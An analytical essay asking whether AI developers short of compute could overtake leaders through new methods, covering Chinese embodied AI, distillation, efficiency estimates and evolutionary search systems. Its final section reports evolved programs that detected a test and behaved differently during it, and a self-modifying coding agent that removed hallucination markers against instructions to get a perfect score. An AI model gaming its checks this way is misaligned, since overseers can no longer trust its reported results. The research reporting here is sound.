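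- In February 2025, Beijing set itself the goal of deploying about 10,000 robots and building a local industry worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion).
- In March 2025, the premier's annual work report mentioned embodied AI for the first time.
- In October 2025, the Communist Party's Central Committee named it among the technologies whose development it wanted to accelerate.

These are mostly industry targets, and they don't show how much China spends on research into new kinds of AI. The research literature also looks fairly small. Tsinghua University published 43 papers on embodied AI in nearly four years, the most of any institution in CSET's count. Hannas and colleagues acknowledge that the work might only produce better robots, since giving AI a body won't automatically lead to AGI.

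Embodied AI can use language models rather than replace them. China's industry ministry wants large models to serve as the brains of humanoid robots, and the neuroscientist Pu Muming, who expects robots to be the most active field of the next decade, describes the language model's role in the same way. In a commentary, CSET describes China as investing in language models and several other approaches at once. By that account, the government has diversified without switching away from language models.

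In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian gives a persuasive account of why Chinese developers are interested in embodiment. Many American labs expect AI to accelerate its own development by automating coding and research. If they are right, China's shortage of chips is a crippling problem. Chinese developers therefore have an incentive to favor a theory in which robots, factories and data from the physical world matter more, and in which AGI takes long enough for China's chip supply to improve. Qian thinks the scientists sincerely believe this theory, and that their beliefs probably developed together with the chip shortage and the government's interest in practical uses. She applies the same reasoning to Americans, who have plenty of chips and believe that chips will decide the outcome.

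The beliefs are older than the shortage. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University pioneered embodied AI in China in the 1980s, decades before the United States began restricting exports of AI chips in 2022. CSET's count of papers starts to climb steadily in 2023, soon after the first controls but also soon after the release of ChatGPT, which made every kind of AI research more popular. The shortage may have given an old idea more supporters, but the dates alone can't prove it.

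### What the leading Chinese labs do instead

Most of the companies behind China's strongest models have responded to their shortage of compute by working harder at the standard paradigm. They look for chips wherever they can, make their models more efficient, and train them on the outputs of American models.

Moonshot is the most successful example. When it released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it described the model as competitive with Anthropic's Fable 5, then the most advanced model widely available (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. To develop it, Moonshot pieced together computing capacity from several cloud providers (Semafor, *Chinese tech grapples with compute shortage*). It plans a still larger model, for which it needs more advanced Nvidia chips (OODA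 Loop, *Moonshot AI plans larger model despite US chip restrictions*). Moonshot has come this close to the frontier by following the leaders, so it has a lot to lose by trying a different approach.

Chinese developers now routinely train their models on the outputs of American ones. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one typical project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's models. A former Alibaba engineer said the method appeals to developers short of compute because they can pay for an expensive answer once and reuse it many times.

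The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Scarce compute could therefore make a change of paradigm less likely. If learning from a better model takes the least compute, researchers will spend their time on that rather than on new paradigms.

Sources disagree about how much Chinese labs owe to distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers credited better engineering, algorithms and data as well. A recent delay at Z.ai suggests that distillation matters a good deal. According to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai had planned to release a model with about 3 trillion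 parameters in November, but American companies' safeguards against distillation have helped delay it.

Z.ai illustrates the gap between how people in the industry describe AGI and what their companies build. Tang, its founder, has argued that human-level AI must be "embodied in the world", and its chief executive, Zhang Peng, describes AGI as a loop in which a system acts, observes the results and modifies itself. Yet Z.ai's next flagship is a very large language model. While customers waited for it, the company released a smaller one with 750 billion parameters, which it says performs as well as models about three or four times the size because of a new design. The saving is impressive if the claim holds up, but it came from improving a language model the company already had.

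The compute shortage is now much worse for these companies. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for data centers abroad to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing power. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the rule and the crackdown on distillation as a joint attack on tactics these companies have long relied on. If copying ever stops being worthwhile, that change should begin under these restrictions.

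People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute. They did not mention any change of method. This is the clearest evidence so far against the idea that a worsening shortage makes developers switch methods, but the sources were anonymous and were discussing release dates only a week after the rule took effect. A company might also keep a risky research project secret.

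The shock does make switching more attractive. In the earlier example of a developer for which second place is worth a tenth of first, switching is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 10%. If slower releases halved the value of copying, that threshold would fall to 5%. Moonshot may still think its odds are worse than that, or it may expect to find other ways to get chips.

Some Chinese developers are already using AI to help build AI. Qian reports that the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab, says its system discovered over 100 new neural network architectures in two days, and that AI was writing 80% of MiniMax's new code by February 2026. Z.ai and Moonshot are also investing heavily in coding agents. Qian considers this self-improvement, though the companies rarely use the term. But American labs do the same things with more compute. For now, Chinese companies use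 these agents to improve their language models, and there is little sign that any company is making a self-improvement loop its main source of progress.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Sakana looks to Japanese manufacturing for a precedent, but Japan has also tried to leapfrog the leaders in computing. In the early 1980s IBM dominated the industry, and Japanese companies such as Fujitsu and Hitachi did well by selling machines that could run IBM's software. The government didn't want Japan to remain a follower, so in 1982 its trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a ten-year plan to skip ahead to computers that could reason, draw on large stores of knowledge and understand ordinary language.

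The project bet on logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the machine derives the conclusions, so the programmer doesn't have to write out each step. Because this was slow on ordinary computers, the researchers designed special ones in which many processors worked on a problem at the same time. The government spent several hundred million dollars, and the big electronics companies lent the project some of their researchers.

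By 1992 the researchers had built working machines with hundreds of processors, along with an operating system and programming languages for them. This was an engineering achievement, but hardly anyone wanted the machines. Ordinary processors had improved so quickly that special hardware for logic had lost most of its advantage, and nobody had found a way to use fast logical deduction to make computers understand language. The ministry gave the software away, and Japan didn't overtake the United States.

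The project also provoked a response from the United States, which was in the lead. American companies formed a research consortium, and the US defense research agency DARPA began its Strategic Computing program, which spent about $1 billion over the following decade. Much of that program disappointed too, but a developer that publicly announces a plan to leapfrog everyone, as Sakana also has, can't expect its rivals to ignore it.

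In the leapfrogging model of Brezis and colleagues, the laggard wins because the new technology is better than the old one once people have enough experience with it. The Fifth Generation researchers gained ten years of experience, and their technology still fell short. But Japan's computer makers lost little because they had kept building conventional machines. Like China's embodied AI programs, the project was a side bet by a government that could absorb the loss.

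One failure isn't enough to estimate how often such bets succeed, and neither is the manufacturing success that Sakana prefers to cite. But the project shows that scarce resources can make a method attractive without making it more likely to work.

### How often a shortage leads to a switch

Most far-behind developers with strong models copy the leaders. A minority have bet on something else, but no company in the cases here made an unproven paradigm its main source of progress after following the leaders and running short of compute. The companies that bet everything on a different method did so from the beginning, and governments that support alternatives also support language models.

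Companies like Moonshot may be exploring more unproven paradigms than published evidence shows, and some startups may be doing less novel work than their funding announcements promise. Startups have an incentive to advertise how different they are because investors are paying for that difference, while an established lab gains nothing by announcing an experiment that might fail.

Even a single developer can have mixed motives. Sakana is short of compute, has long been interested in evolution and wants to impress its government. Flapping Airplanes treats the standard paradigm's need for data and compute as a flaw, which is partly a scientific belief and partly a business plan. So a shortage of compute is at most one of several reasons to try a new method, and a poor predictor of who will try one. If the new rule holds and distillation keeps getting harder, what Moonshot and Z.ai do in 2027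 will be a better test than anything so far.

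## How much a new method would have to save to overtake

A far-behind developer can overtake the leader by switching methods only if the new method saves more compute than the developer lacks. Researchers measure such savings by the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to match an old method's result. Because that factor can change with scale, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a function, f(C). If the old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance, the new one needs C/f(C).

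Suppose the leader uses the old method with compute C and a rival uses the new one with C/g, where g is the size of the gap. The rival needs C/f(C) to match the leader, so it overtakes when

f(C) > g.

For a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute, g is 10. If its new method has a gain of 3, it does about as well as it would using the old method with 30% of the leader's compute. With a gain of 10 it matches the leader, and with a gain of 20 it performs as if it had roughly twice the leader's compute. If Z.ai's and MiniMax's training runs were as far behind Anthropic's as their budgets were in 2025, Z.ai would need a gain of more than 18 to overtake Anthropic, and MiniMax more than 28.

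### What raises or lowers the bar

A developer can shrink the gap a little by concentrating its compute on final training runs. OpenAI spent about a tenth of its research compute on these runs in 2024. A rival with a tenth of OpenAI's budget that put a fifth of it into final runs would face a fivefold gap in those runs instead of a tenfold one. But it would have less compute left for the experiments it needs to find a better method.

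Copying the leader might reduce the required saving further. In the earlier example, where training on the leader's outputs made a tenfold gap equivalent to a 2.5-fold one, the new method would need only a 2.5-fold gain. But the two savings may not simply multiply, and copying is more useful for catching up than for getting ahead.

A new method may have to save more in training if its models cost more to run, because f(C) covers only training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but these models also cost much more to run. A developer short of compute gains less from a method that saves compute in training but needs more each time someone uses the model.

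The condition is easiest to meet if a new kind of system can do something that a transformer couldn't do with any amount of compute. For that ability, f is effectively infinite, and the size of the leader's data centers doesn't matter. Some people who back unproven paradigms expect something like this. Others, such as the researcher Steven Byrnes, expect a different kind of AI to need very little compute, which implies an enormous f.

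### What past improvements saved

Most evidence about f comes from language models. By one widely used estimate, they became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, which would make a tenfold gain look fairly ordinary. Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the sources of that 22,000-fold gain.

The researchers began with a small modern transformer and undid its improvements one at a time, such as the way it tracks word order or the procedure that adjusts its parameters. They measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss, a score for how badly it predicts text. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The researchers also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the kind of network that transformers replaced. Together, the tested improvements, including the switch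 from LSTMs, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with generous outside estimates for improvements they didn't test, such as better data, the total came to a factor of about 76.

They propose that scale explains the rest. They trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, all tiny by current standards, with at most 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Their fitted curves imply that the transformer's gain passes 10 when the LSTM uses around 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute they assume for a typical large training run in 2023.

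Extrapolating to that 2023 scale, Gundlach and colleagues can account for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. Switching from LSTMs to early transformers contributes a factor of 352, and changing how developers divide compute between model size and training data contributes another factor of 3.7. Both gains grow with scale. Together they make up 88% of the total, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply.

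These totals are sensitive to their assumptions. If the difference in slope between the LSTM and transformer curves were 25% smaller or larger, the total of 3,360 could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of compute. The LSTM might also have scaled better if researchers had spent as many years tuning it as they have spent tuning transformers. The measured rise from 7.9 to 29 doesn't depend on the extrapolation, although better tuning might change it too.

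The size of a gain also depends on what the new method is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token. As these models get larger over time, their advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two if the saving doesn't depend on scale. A startup could therefore truthfully advertise a huge gain over an old baseline while having almost none over the leader's current method.

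### Small developers gain less and may not notice

If f grows with compute, the developers with the most compute benefit most from new methods. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms increased efficiency by a factor of thousands at the frontier, but perhaps by a factor of only about 20 at 10¹⁶ operations, which is less than hardware improved over a similar period.

Suppose one developer has ten times the compute of another, and both switch from LSTMs to transformers. Both improve, but the fitted curves show that the developer with more compute gains more, so the other falls further behind. For each to match its new results with LSTMs, the first developer would need about 24 times as much compute as the second, rather than ten times.

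A scale-dependent method can also look ordinary, or even bad, in the small tests that a developer with little money can afford. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested several known improvements on language models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Two of them simplified attention, which a transformer uses to relate tokens to one another. Both made the smaller model less efficient, with gains of 0.67 and 0.52, where 1 means no change. In the larger model the gains were 0.93 and 0.96, so the penalty nearly vanished. A researcher who had tested only the smaller model would probably have dropped both ideas.

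This is weak evidence for a general rule, because it comes from short runs at only two model sizes. The results for the larger model are also inconsistent, since both methods ended with a lower loss than the baseline, which should mean a gain above 1. Three improvements that Sanderson and colleagues classify as independent of scale had a combined gain of 3.5 in the smaller model but only 1.8 in the larger one. A method that looks good in small tests may therefore help less as models grow, which is the opposite risk.

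Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that more compute makes a good scale-dependent method easier to spot. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so clearly at today's scale that someone would notice. So a leader that runs large experiments has a better chance of finding such methods by accident. Forethought also cites studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts models grows with scale, reaching 7-fold or even 20-fold, so scale dependence may be more common than Gundlach and colleagues found.

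### What finished models show

Small experiments may miss what companies know but don't publish. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) looked for signs of this unpublished knowledge in the results of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, with its training compute, release date and developer. If a developer's models consistently scored higher than compute and release date predicted, the researchers counted the difference as that developer's own advantage.

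At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of performance. The compute behind the top-scoring model rose almost 5,000-fold over the period, while improvements shared by the whole field were worth a factor of 7.5. The best models were overwhelmingly the ones with the most compute, so there are few precedents here for a far-behind developer to overtake with a new method.

Below the frontier, methods made a much bigger difference. Some developers used compute up to 61 times more efficiently than others, well above the factor of 10 that a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute needs to catch up. A company that could keep such an advantage in its largest training runs could overtake the leader.

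There are good reasons to think it couldn't. The factor of 61 compares Microsoft with a group of small developers, not with the leader. Microsoft is known for its Phi models, which are small and were trained partly on text written by larger models, so some of its advantage probably comes from a form of copying. DeepSeek, famous for its efficiency, had a factor of only 2.3. Mertens and colleagues also found a hint, though not a statistically significant one, that developers of smaller models are more efficient.

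Compute efficiency also varies widely within companies. After allowing for compute and release date, a developer's models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th. On a set of hard math problems, the difference was 186-fold. Some models were specialized or tuned for these kinds of tests, so a large gain on one benchmark is poor evidence of a gain in general capability.

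### A tenfold gain in years of ordinary progress

A developer that finds a method with a tenfold efficiency gain has made some number of years of the whole field's normal progress at once. That number is uncertain because, as Tadepalli (2026) observes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, sources disagree about the rate of efficiency progress by an order of magnitude.

At the low end of the estimates, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with combinations of public recipes and datasets from each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data improved efficiency by a factor of 12, newer recipes by 3.7, and both together by only about 15, or 1.57 a year. They warn that their models were too small to capture gains that appear at scale. At the high end, an Epoch AI author guesses that efficiency improves tenfold a year when training after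 pretraining is included, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Years of progress equal to a gain of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Pretraining of small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 5.1 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining at frontier scale, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| The earlier 22,000-fold estimate | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess for recent years | 10 | 1.0 |

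To match the leader, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute has to be one to five years ahead of everyone else in software. The faster the field improves, the less remarkable a tenfold gain is, but the sooner everyone else will have one too. A project that takes three years to produce a tenfold gain won't have caught up at all if the leader's own method has also improved tenfold in that time.

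### Finding a method can be cheap

Discovering a better method takes far less compute than using it at the frontier. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 improvements used in Meta's Llama and DeepSeek's open models, and estimated the compute used for experiments in the papers that introduced them. About half would have been possible with either no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or no more than eight H100 chips. Nine needed almost no compute because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. The researchers who introduced the transformer trained each of their models on a single machine with eight chips.

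Any of the far-behind developers described so far could afford experiments like these. The hardware used in such experiments has roughly doubled each year. If that trend continues, the typical new method in 2028 would need around a thousand H100s, which would be expensive for a small company but not for a national project.

Discovery takes more compute than these figures include, since Barnett had to leave out failed experiments and much of the later work that showed which ideas hold up at scale. A scale-dependent method needs those later tests to show that it is worth adopting. Barnett also counts all 36 improvements equally. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that one or two changes account for most of the gains, having enough compute to discover half of the improvements doesn't give a developer half the progress. Still, a lack of compute doesn't by itself stop a small team from having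 the right idea.

### Whether scarcity would produce different methods

All this evidence, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, concerns neural networks that learn to predict text. That switch is the most useful precedent here because it was a real change of architecture and the transformer was unproven in 2017. But an evolutionary system or a robot that learns by acting might have a very different f, and loss on text may not be a sensible way to measure it.

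New methods may not have to favor scale. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest that researchers may have developed methods that suit large amounts of compute because developers were adding so much of it. When budgets quadruple every year, a method that helps only small training runs soon becomes useless to the leaders, so few people look for one. If compute stopped growing, or if a developer expected to be short of it for years, researchers might find methods that make much better use of small runs. Cunningham and colleagues note that academic labs already do this to some extent. Barnett also thinks strict limits on compute could plausibly shift research toward methods that need less of it.

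This is a good objection, and it applies directly to far-behind developers, since they are the ones with a reason to look for a new method. A method that saves a lot in small runs and little in large ones would also be ideal for them, because the leader would gain less from copying it.

But f(C) has to exceed g at the leader's scale, so a method that helps only with small models isn't enough. The small developer needs one that keeps its advantage up to the leader's level of performance and then, ideally, stops helping. Such a method could exist, but few methods would fit that description. For a decade, universities have had little compute and a strong incentive to find methods that don't need it, and they haven't overtaken the leaders.

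### How often jumps this large happen

Sudden jumps in technology are rare, but they do happen. AI Impacts, a research group, searched several dozen technological trends for them and found about ten that were worth more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. They include the first nuclear weapons and the high-temperature superconductors that followed Bednorz and Müller's discovery. The group chose trends partly because it expected to find jumps in them, so a random selection would probably contain fewer.

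Overtaking the leader in AI wouldn't require a dramatic gain in efficiency. The field moves so fast that a tenfold gain is worth only a few years of normal progress, and language models have had two candidates for a gain of that size since 2012. The transformer, introduced in 2017, passed a tenfold gain at a very small scale. Reasoning models, announced in 2024, were worth about tenfold by the estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite. Mixture-of-experts models could be a third candidate if the higher estimates of their gain are right.

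Two discoveries of this size in about 13 years is one every six or seven years for the entire field. Both came from companies with a lot of compute, Google and OpenAI. If far-behind developers made one in five of the next ones, which may be generous given that record, the chance that at least one of them makes such a discovery in a given year would be about 3%. The chance for any single developer is lower. Two cases are far too few for a precise rate, and AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, which could make large discoveries more frequent for everyone, but 3% is a reasonable starting point for the group.

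### How long a lead would last

Once the leader learns of a better method, it can run that method with ten times the follower's compute. If the gain doesn't depend on scale, the old tenfold gap returns. If the gain grows with scale, as the transformer's did, the leader is further ahead than before, as in the example where a tenfold gap had the effect of a 24-fold one.

The leader shouldn't need much computing time to copy the rival's method. Matching the rival's system takes only as much compute as the rival used, which is a tenth of what the leader has. If the leader used all its compute and the work divided perfectly, a training run that took the rival 90 days would take nine. Neither condition is realistic, so the run would take longer than that, but most of the delay would likely come from understanding the method and getting it to work.

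Past cases, including o1 and AlphaFold 2, suggest that copying a new method takes months. Fogelson and colleagues note that cheaper open models have often matched expensive proprietary ones in less than a year. In those cases the followers usually had fewer resources than the developers they copied, so a leader should be faster. It might be slower if the new method is so different that the leader's engineers have to start as beginners, as in the leapfrogging model of Brezis and colleagues. Three months to a year seems a fair guess for how long a leader would take.

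The leader might catch up without copying the method. If the ratio of its compute to the developer's grows by a factor of k each year, and the savings factor f stays constant, the developer's lead disappears after log(f/g)/log(k) years. The table assumes an initial compute gap of g = 10.

| Gain of the new method | Developer's initial edge | Lead lasts if the gap in compute doubles each year | Lead lasts if it quadruples each year |
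|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.2 times | 3 months | 2 months |
| 30 | 3 times | 19 months | 10 months |
| 100 | 10 times | 40 months | 20 months |

Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year, so the last column describes a developer whose own compute isn't growing. A method that only just beats the leader is of little use, because the leader's ordinary growth erases the advantage before anyone has time to copy the method. With a gain of 30 or more, the advantage probably lasts until the leader adopts the method.

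A developer could try to use its lead to buy the compute it lacks. Having the best model would attract customers and investors, and startups have recently raised a billion dollars with much weaker results. But if a rival has ten times as much compute and quadruples it in a year, the developer would have to increase its own fortyfold to catch up in that time. It couldn't build data centers that fast just by spending more, and a Chinese company would also need chips that export controls are meant to keep from it.

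The other way to make a lead last is to use the better system to find the next improvement before the former leader catches up. That works only if the system speeds up research a great deal without needing much more compute for experiments.

### What secrecy changes

Secrecy delays leaders in copying a new method. Mertens and colleagues measured developer effects as averages over two and a half years, which suggests that some advantages don't leak immediately. Part of such an advantage can be data or engineering skill, which are harder to steal or guess than a single idea.

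Keeping a method secret while selling the product is difficult, though. As a customer, the leader can train on the new model's outputs, just as far-behind developers now train on the leader's. Employees who change jobs and investors who talk to one another can also leak the method. Even if nothing leaks, a rival that sees an unexplained jump in performance knows there is something to find and can use a lot of compute to look for it.

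A developer could avoid most of this by not releasing the system, but then it would earn no revenue from it. A government could afford that more easily than a startup. A hidden lead might last for years, but it would be harder to turn into more compute, since buying large numbers of chips attracts attention.

Leaders keep secrets too, which raises the gain a challenger needs by an amount it doesn't know. The f in the overtaking condition compares the new method with the one the leader uses, but a far-behind developer can test only against public methods. If the leader has unpublished improvements that halve the compute it needs, a rival with a tenth of its compute needs a gain of 20 over the best public method. A team that measures a gain of 12 could believe it is about to overtake the leader when it is still well behind.

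## Open-ended evolutionary search

A developer that doesn't know which new method would save enough compute can use evolutionary search to look for one, testing many variants and building on the best. Older versions made random changes to programs, most of which broke them. Newer ones use a language model to write each change, so more of the variants work. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, probably the best-known system of this kind, has improved algorithms and the low-level code that runs on AI chips.

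*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) traces the idea of searching without a fixed end point to artificial life, a field that tries to build systems that innovate continually, as biological evolution does. Most current systems are only partly open-ended, because people still choose the score the search optimizes. But these systems do keep some variants that look unpromising, in case those lead to something better later.

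### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies this kind of search to an AI agent that writes code. It takes half its name from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Nobody can prove such things about real AI systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used tests instead. They started with one simple agent, made up of a language model and some code that let it run commands and edit files. Their system then repeats these steps:

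1. It picks a parent from an archive of every working agent so far.
2. A second language model reads the record of a task the parent failed and suggests one improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest children attempt another 140.
5. A child that still works joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

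In the first step, an agent that solves a share α of its tasks and has n working children gets the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is its weight divided by the total weight of all agents. An agent that solves half its tasks starts with about ten times the weight of one that solves a fifth, but loses that advantage after nine or ten working children. The search therefore favors strong agents but can still select weaker ones.

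After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, another programming test, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, which any far-behind developer could afford.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the search with parts removed. When the original agent made every change, so that improved agents never worked on their own code, the best score on SWE-bench was 39%. Without the archive, it was 23%. These comparisons favor the full system somewhat, because it cost more than twice as much to run as either alternative. Only about half of the agents the full system produced could still edit code.

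### What the search left unchanged

The search changed only the code around the agent's language model, which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench run. Changes that helped included letting the agent replace one piece of text in a file instead of rewriting the whole file, and having it make several attempts and choose the best. Human engineers use the same techniques, and the final agent still fell short of the best proprietary agents.

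Improvements like these don't give a far-behind developer much of an advantage over a leader with a better model. When Zhang and colleagues put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the agent evolved on SWE-bench, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19% in the original agent. A leader that copied the code would gain at least as much as the developer that invented it. However, the agent evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini improved the scores of two Claude models by only about one percentage point. A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, also produced an agent that works with stronger models. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that this agent solved 57% of a smaller set of SWE-bench tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5, matching the best agents built by hand.

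The Darwin Gödel Machine also couldn't change its own rules for choosing which agents to modify and which new versions to keep. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes later systems, such as Hyperagents, that can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. But to overtake the leader, a search would probably have to improve how models are built and trained. Zhang and colleagues think the Darwin Gödel Machine could in principle rewrite its own training code, but they left this for later because training models takes so much compute.

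### Searching for better ways to build models

Researchers at Sakana AI have tried to find improvements with fewer trials. Their system, *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025), rejects proposals that are too similar to earlier ones and learns which language models make the most useful suggestions. One test was to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's solution within 150 trials, while earlier systems typically needed thousands.

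Lange and colleagues also used it to improve the training of mixture-of-experts models, which need a formula that spreads work among the parts of the network. They ran only 30 trials because each one meant training a model with 556 million parameters. The best formula they found took one already used to train popular open models and added a term to help underused parts of the network. It also worked in a model with 2.7 billion parameters, where it consistently beat the original. Because it modifies an existing formula, it improves the standard paradigm rather than replacing it.

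The Chinese claim Qian reports, of more than 100 new architectures in two days, probably refers to a system called ASI-Arch. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used it to search for better forms of linear attention, a less compute-intensive substitute for the attention in ordinary transformers. The search had three stages and used DeltaNet, a human-designed architecture, as its baseline.

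| Stage | Parameters | Training tokens | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion | 1,350 of 1,773 designs beat the baseline and passed the other checks |
| Verification | 340 million | 1 billion | 105 of about 150 designs set new records for linear attention in the team's tests |
| Final validation | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | Five designs tested, the best 0.97 points above the baseline |

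The project used about 20,000 GPU hours, so finishing in two days would have required more than 400 GPUs running constantly. That is still little compute compared with a frontier training run.

The improvements were small. On average, the five finalists beat DeltaNet by 0.77 points on the tests that guided the search, but by only 0.29 points on six new ones. They also trained 18% to 32% more slowly and needed at least 40% more memory. Since every model trained on the same amount of text, the new designs used more computing time than the baseline. Their compute-equivalent gain may therefore be close to 1 or below it, although better-optimized code might make them faster.

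The designs weren't very original either. Xu and colleagues had a language model trace where the ideas in each design came from. For the best 105 designs, it attributed about half of the ideas to human papers, most of the rest to lessons from earlier experiments, and only 6.6% to the system's own invention.

Training a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens takes about 10²⁰ operations. The largest training runs now use roughly a million times as many, or more. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a newer search that found a design that beat recent baselines after only 63 trials, but its larger test also used a model with about 1.3 billion parameters. There is no public sign that a leading developer has adopted any of these architectures for a frontier model.

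The clearest contribution of evolutionary search to frontier training came from a leading developer. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had sped up part of the code used to train Gemini, its main family of models, and cut training time by 1%. Google has since used AlphaEvolve for safety work too. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes testing about 2,500 designs for probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. These are useful improvements to existing systems, made by a company with enormous amounts of compute.

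### Whether the search favors developers with more compute

A search with 150 trials takes little compute if each trial only runs a short program. If each trial trains a model, the compute required depends on how large the model must be for the result to hold at full scale. If each trial needs a thousandth of the compute of the final training run, 150 trials use 15% as much as that run, and 1,773 trials, the number ASI-Arch needed, use nearly as much as two final runs. If each trial needs a hundredth, 150 trials use as much as one and a half final runs.

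A leader with ten times the compute could run the same search with a tenth of that share of its compute, or run ten times as many trials. In ASI-Arch's search, the number of record-setting designs grew almost in proportion to the number of experiments, so a leader running more experiments with the same system should find more of them, although many small improvements don't necessarily add up to a large one. A small developer's low-compute tests are also more likely to miss a scale-dependent method.

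It is unclear how much evolution adds to the language model's own suggestions. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony et al., 2026) compares three evolutionary systems with the simplest alternative, which is to ask a model for many independent solutions and keep the best. Researchers usually give both methods the same number of attempts, but an evolutionary attempt uses about six times as many tokens because the model has to read earlier programs first.

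When Oved and colleagues gave evolution and independent sampling the same number of tokens and removed programs that cheated, evolution won 11 of 15 comparisons by 5% or less and narrowly lost one. It won the other three by 23% to 28%, all on the same geometry problem, where editing a good solution kept improving it. Evolution's advantage might have grown with a longer run, since it was still improving when the comparison ended and independent sampling mostly wasn't. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) likewise finds that simple methods often match elaborate evolutionary ones, and that some apparent gains come from human knowledge built into the setup.

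A far-behind developer can afford evolutionary search, but so can other developers. It would help the far-behind developer overtake the leader only if it found something the leader's searches missed, or if the leader didn't search.

### How selection rewards cheating

Evolution favors whatever raises the score, including tricks that defeat the purpose of the test. Researchers knew this long before language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of stories compiled by Joel Lehman and colleagues, describes an experiment by Charles Ofria with programs that copied themselves. Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant separately and removed any that had sped up. The population sped up anyway, because some programs had evolved to detect the test and stop copying themselves during it. Ofria then made the test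 look like their normal environment. Programs then evolved to use their faster methods only some of the time, so some still passed.

None of these programs had any intention of deceiving Ofria. The programs his test failed to catch simply left more descendants.

Something similar happened when Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which sometimes invented the results of a tool instead of running it. They added markers to the record of each real tool use, so a marker in the model's own text meant that the model was imitating a tool. After two modifications, one agent earned a perfect score of 2 by removing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The best agent that didn't cheat scored 1.67. The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and found that cheating was more common when it was visible.

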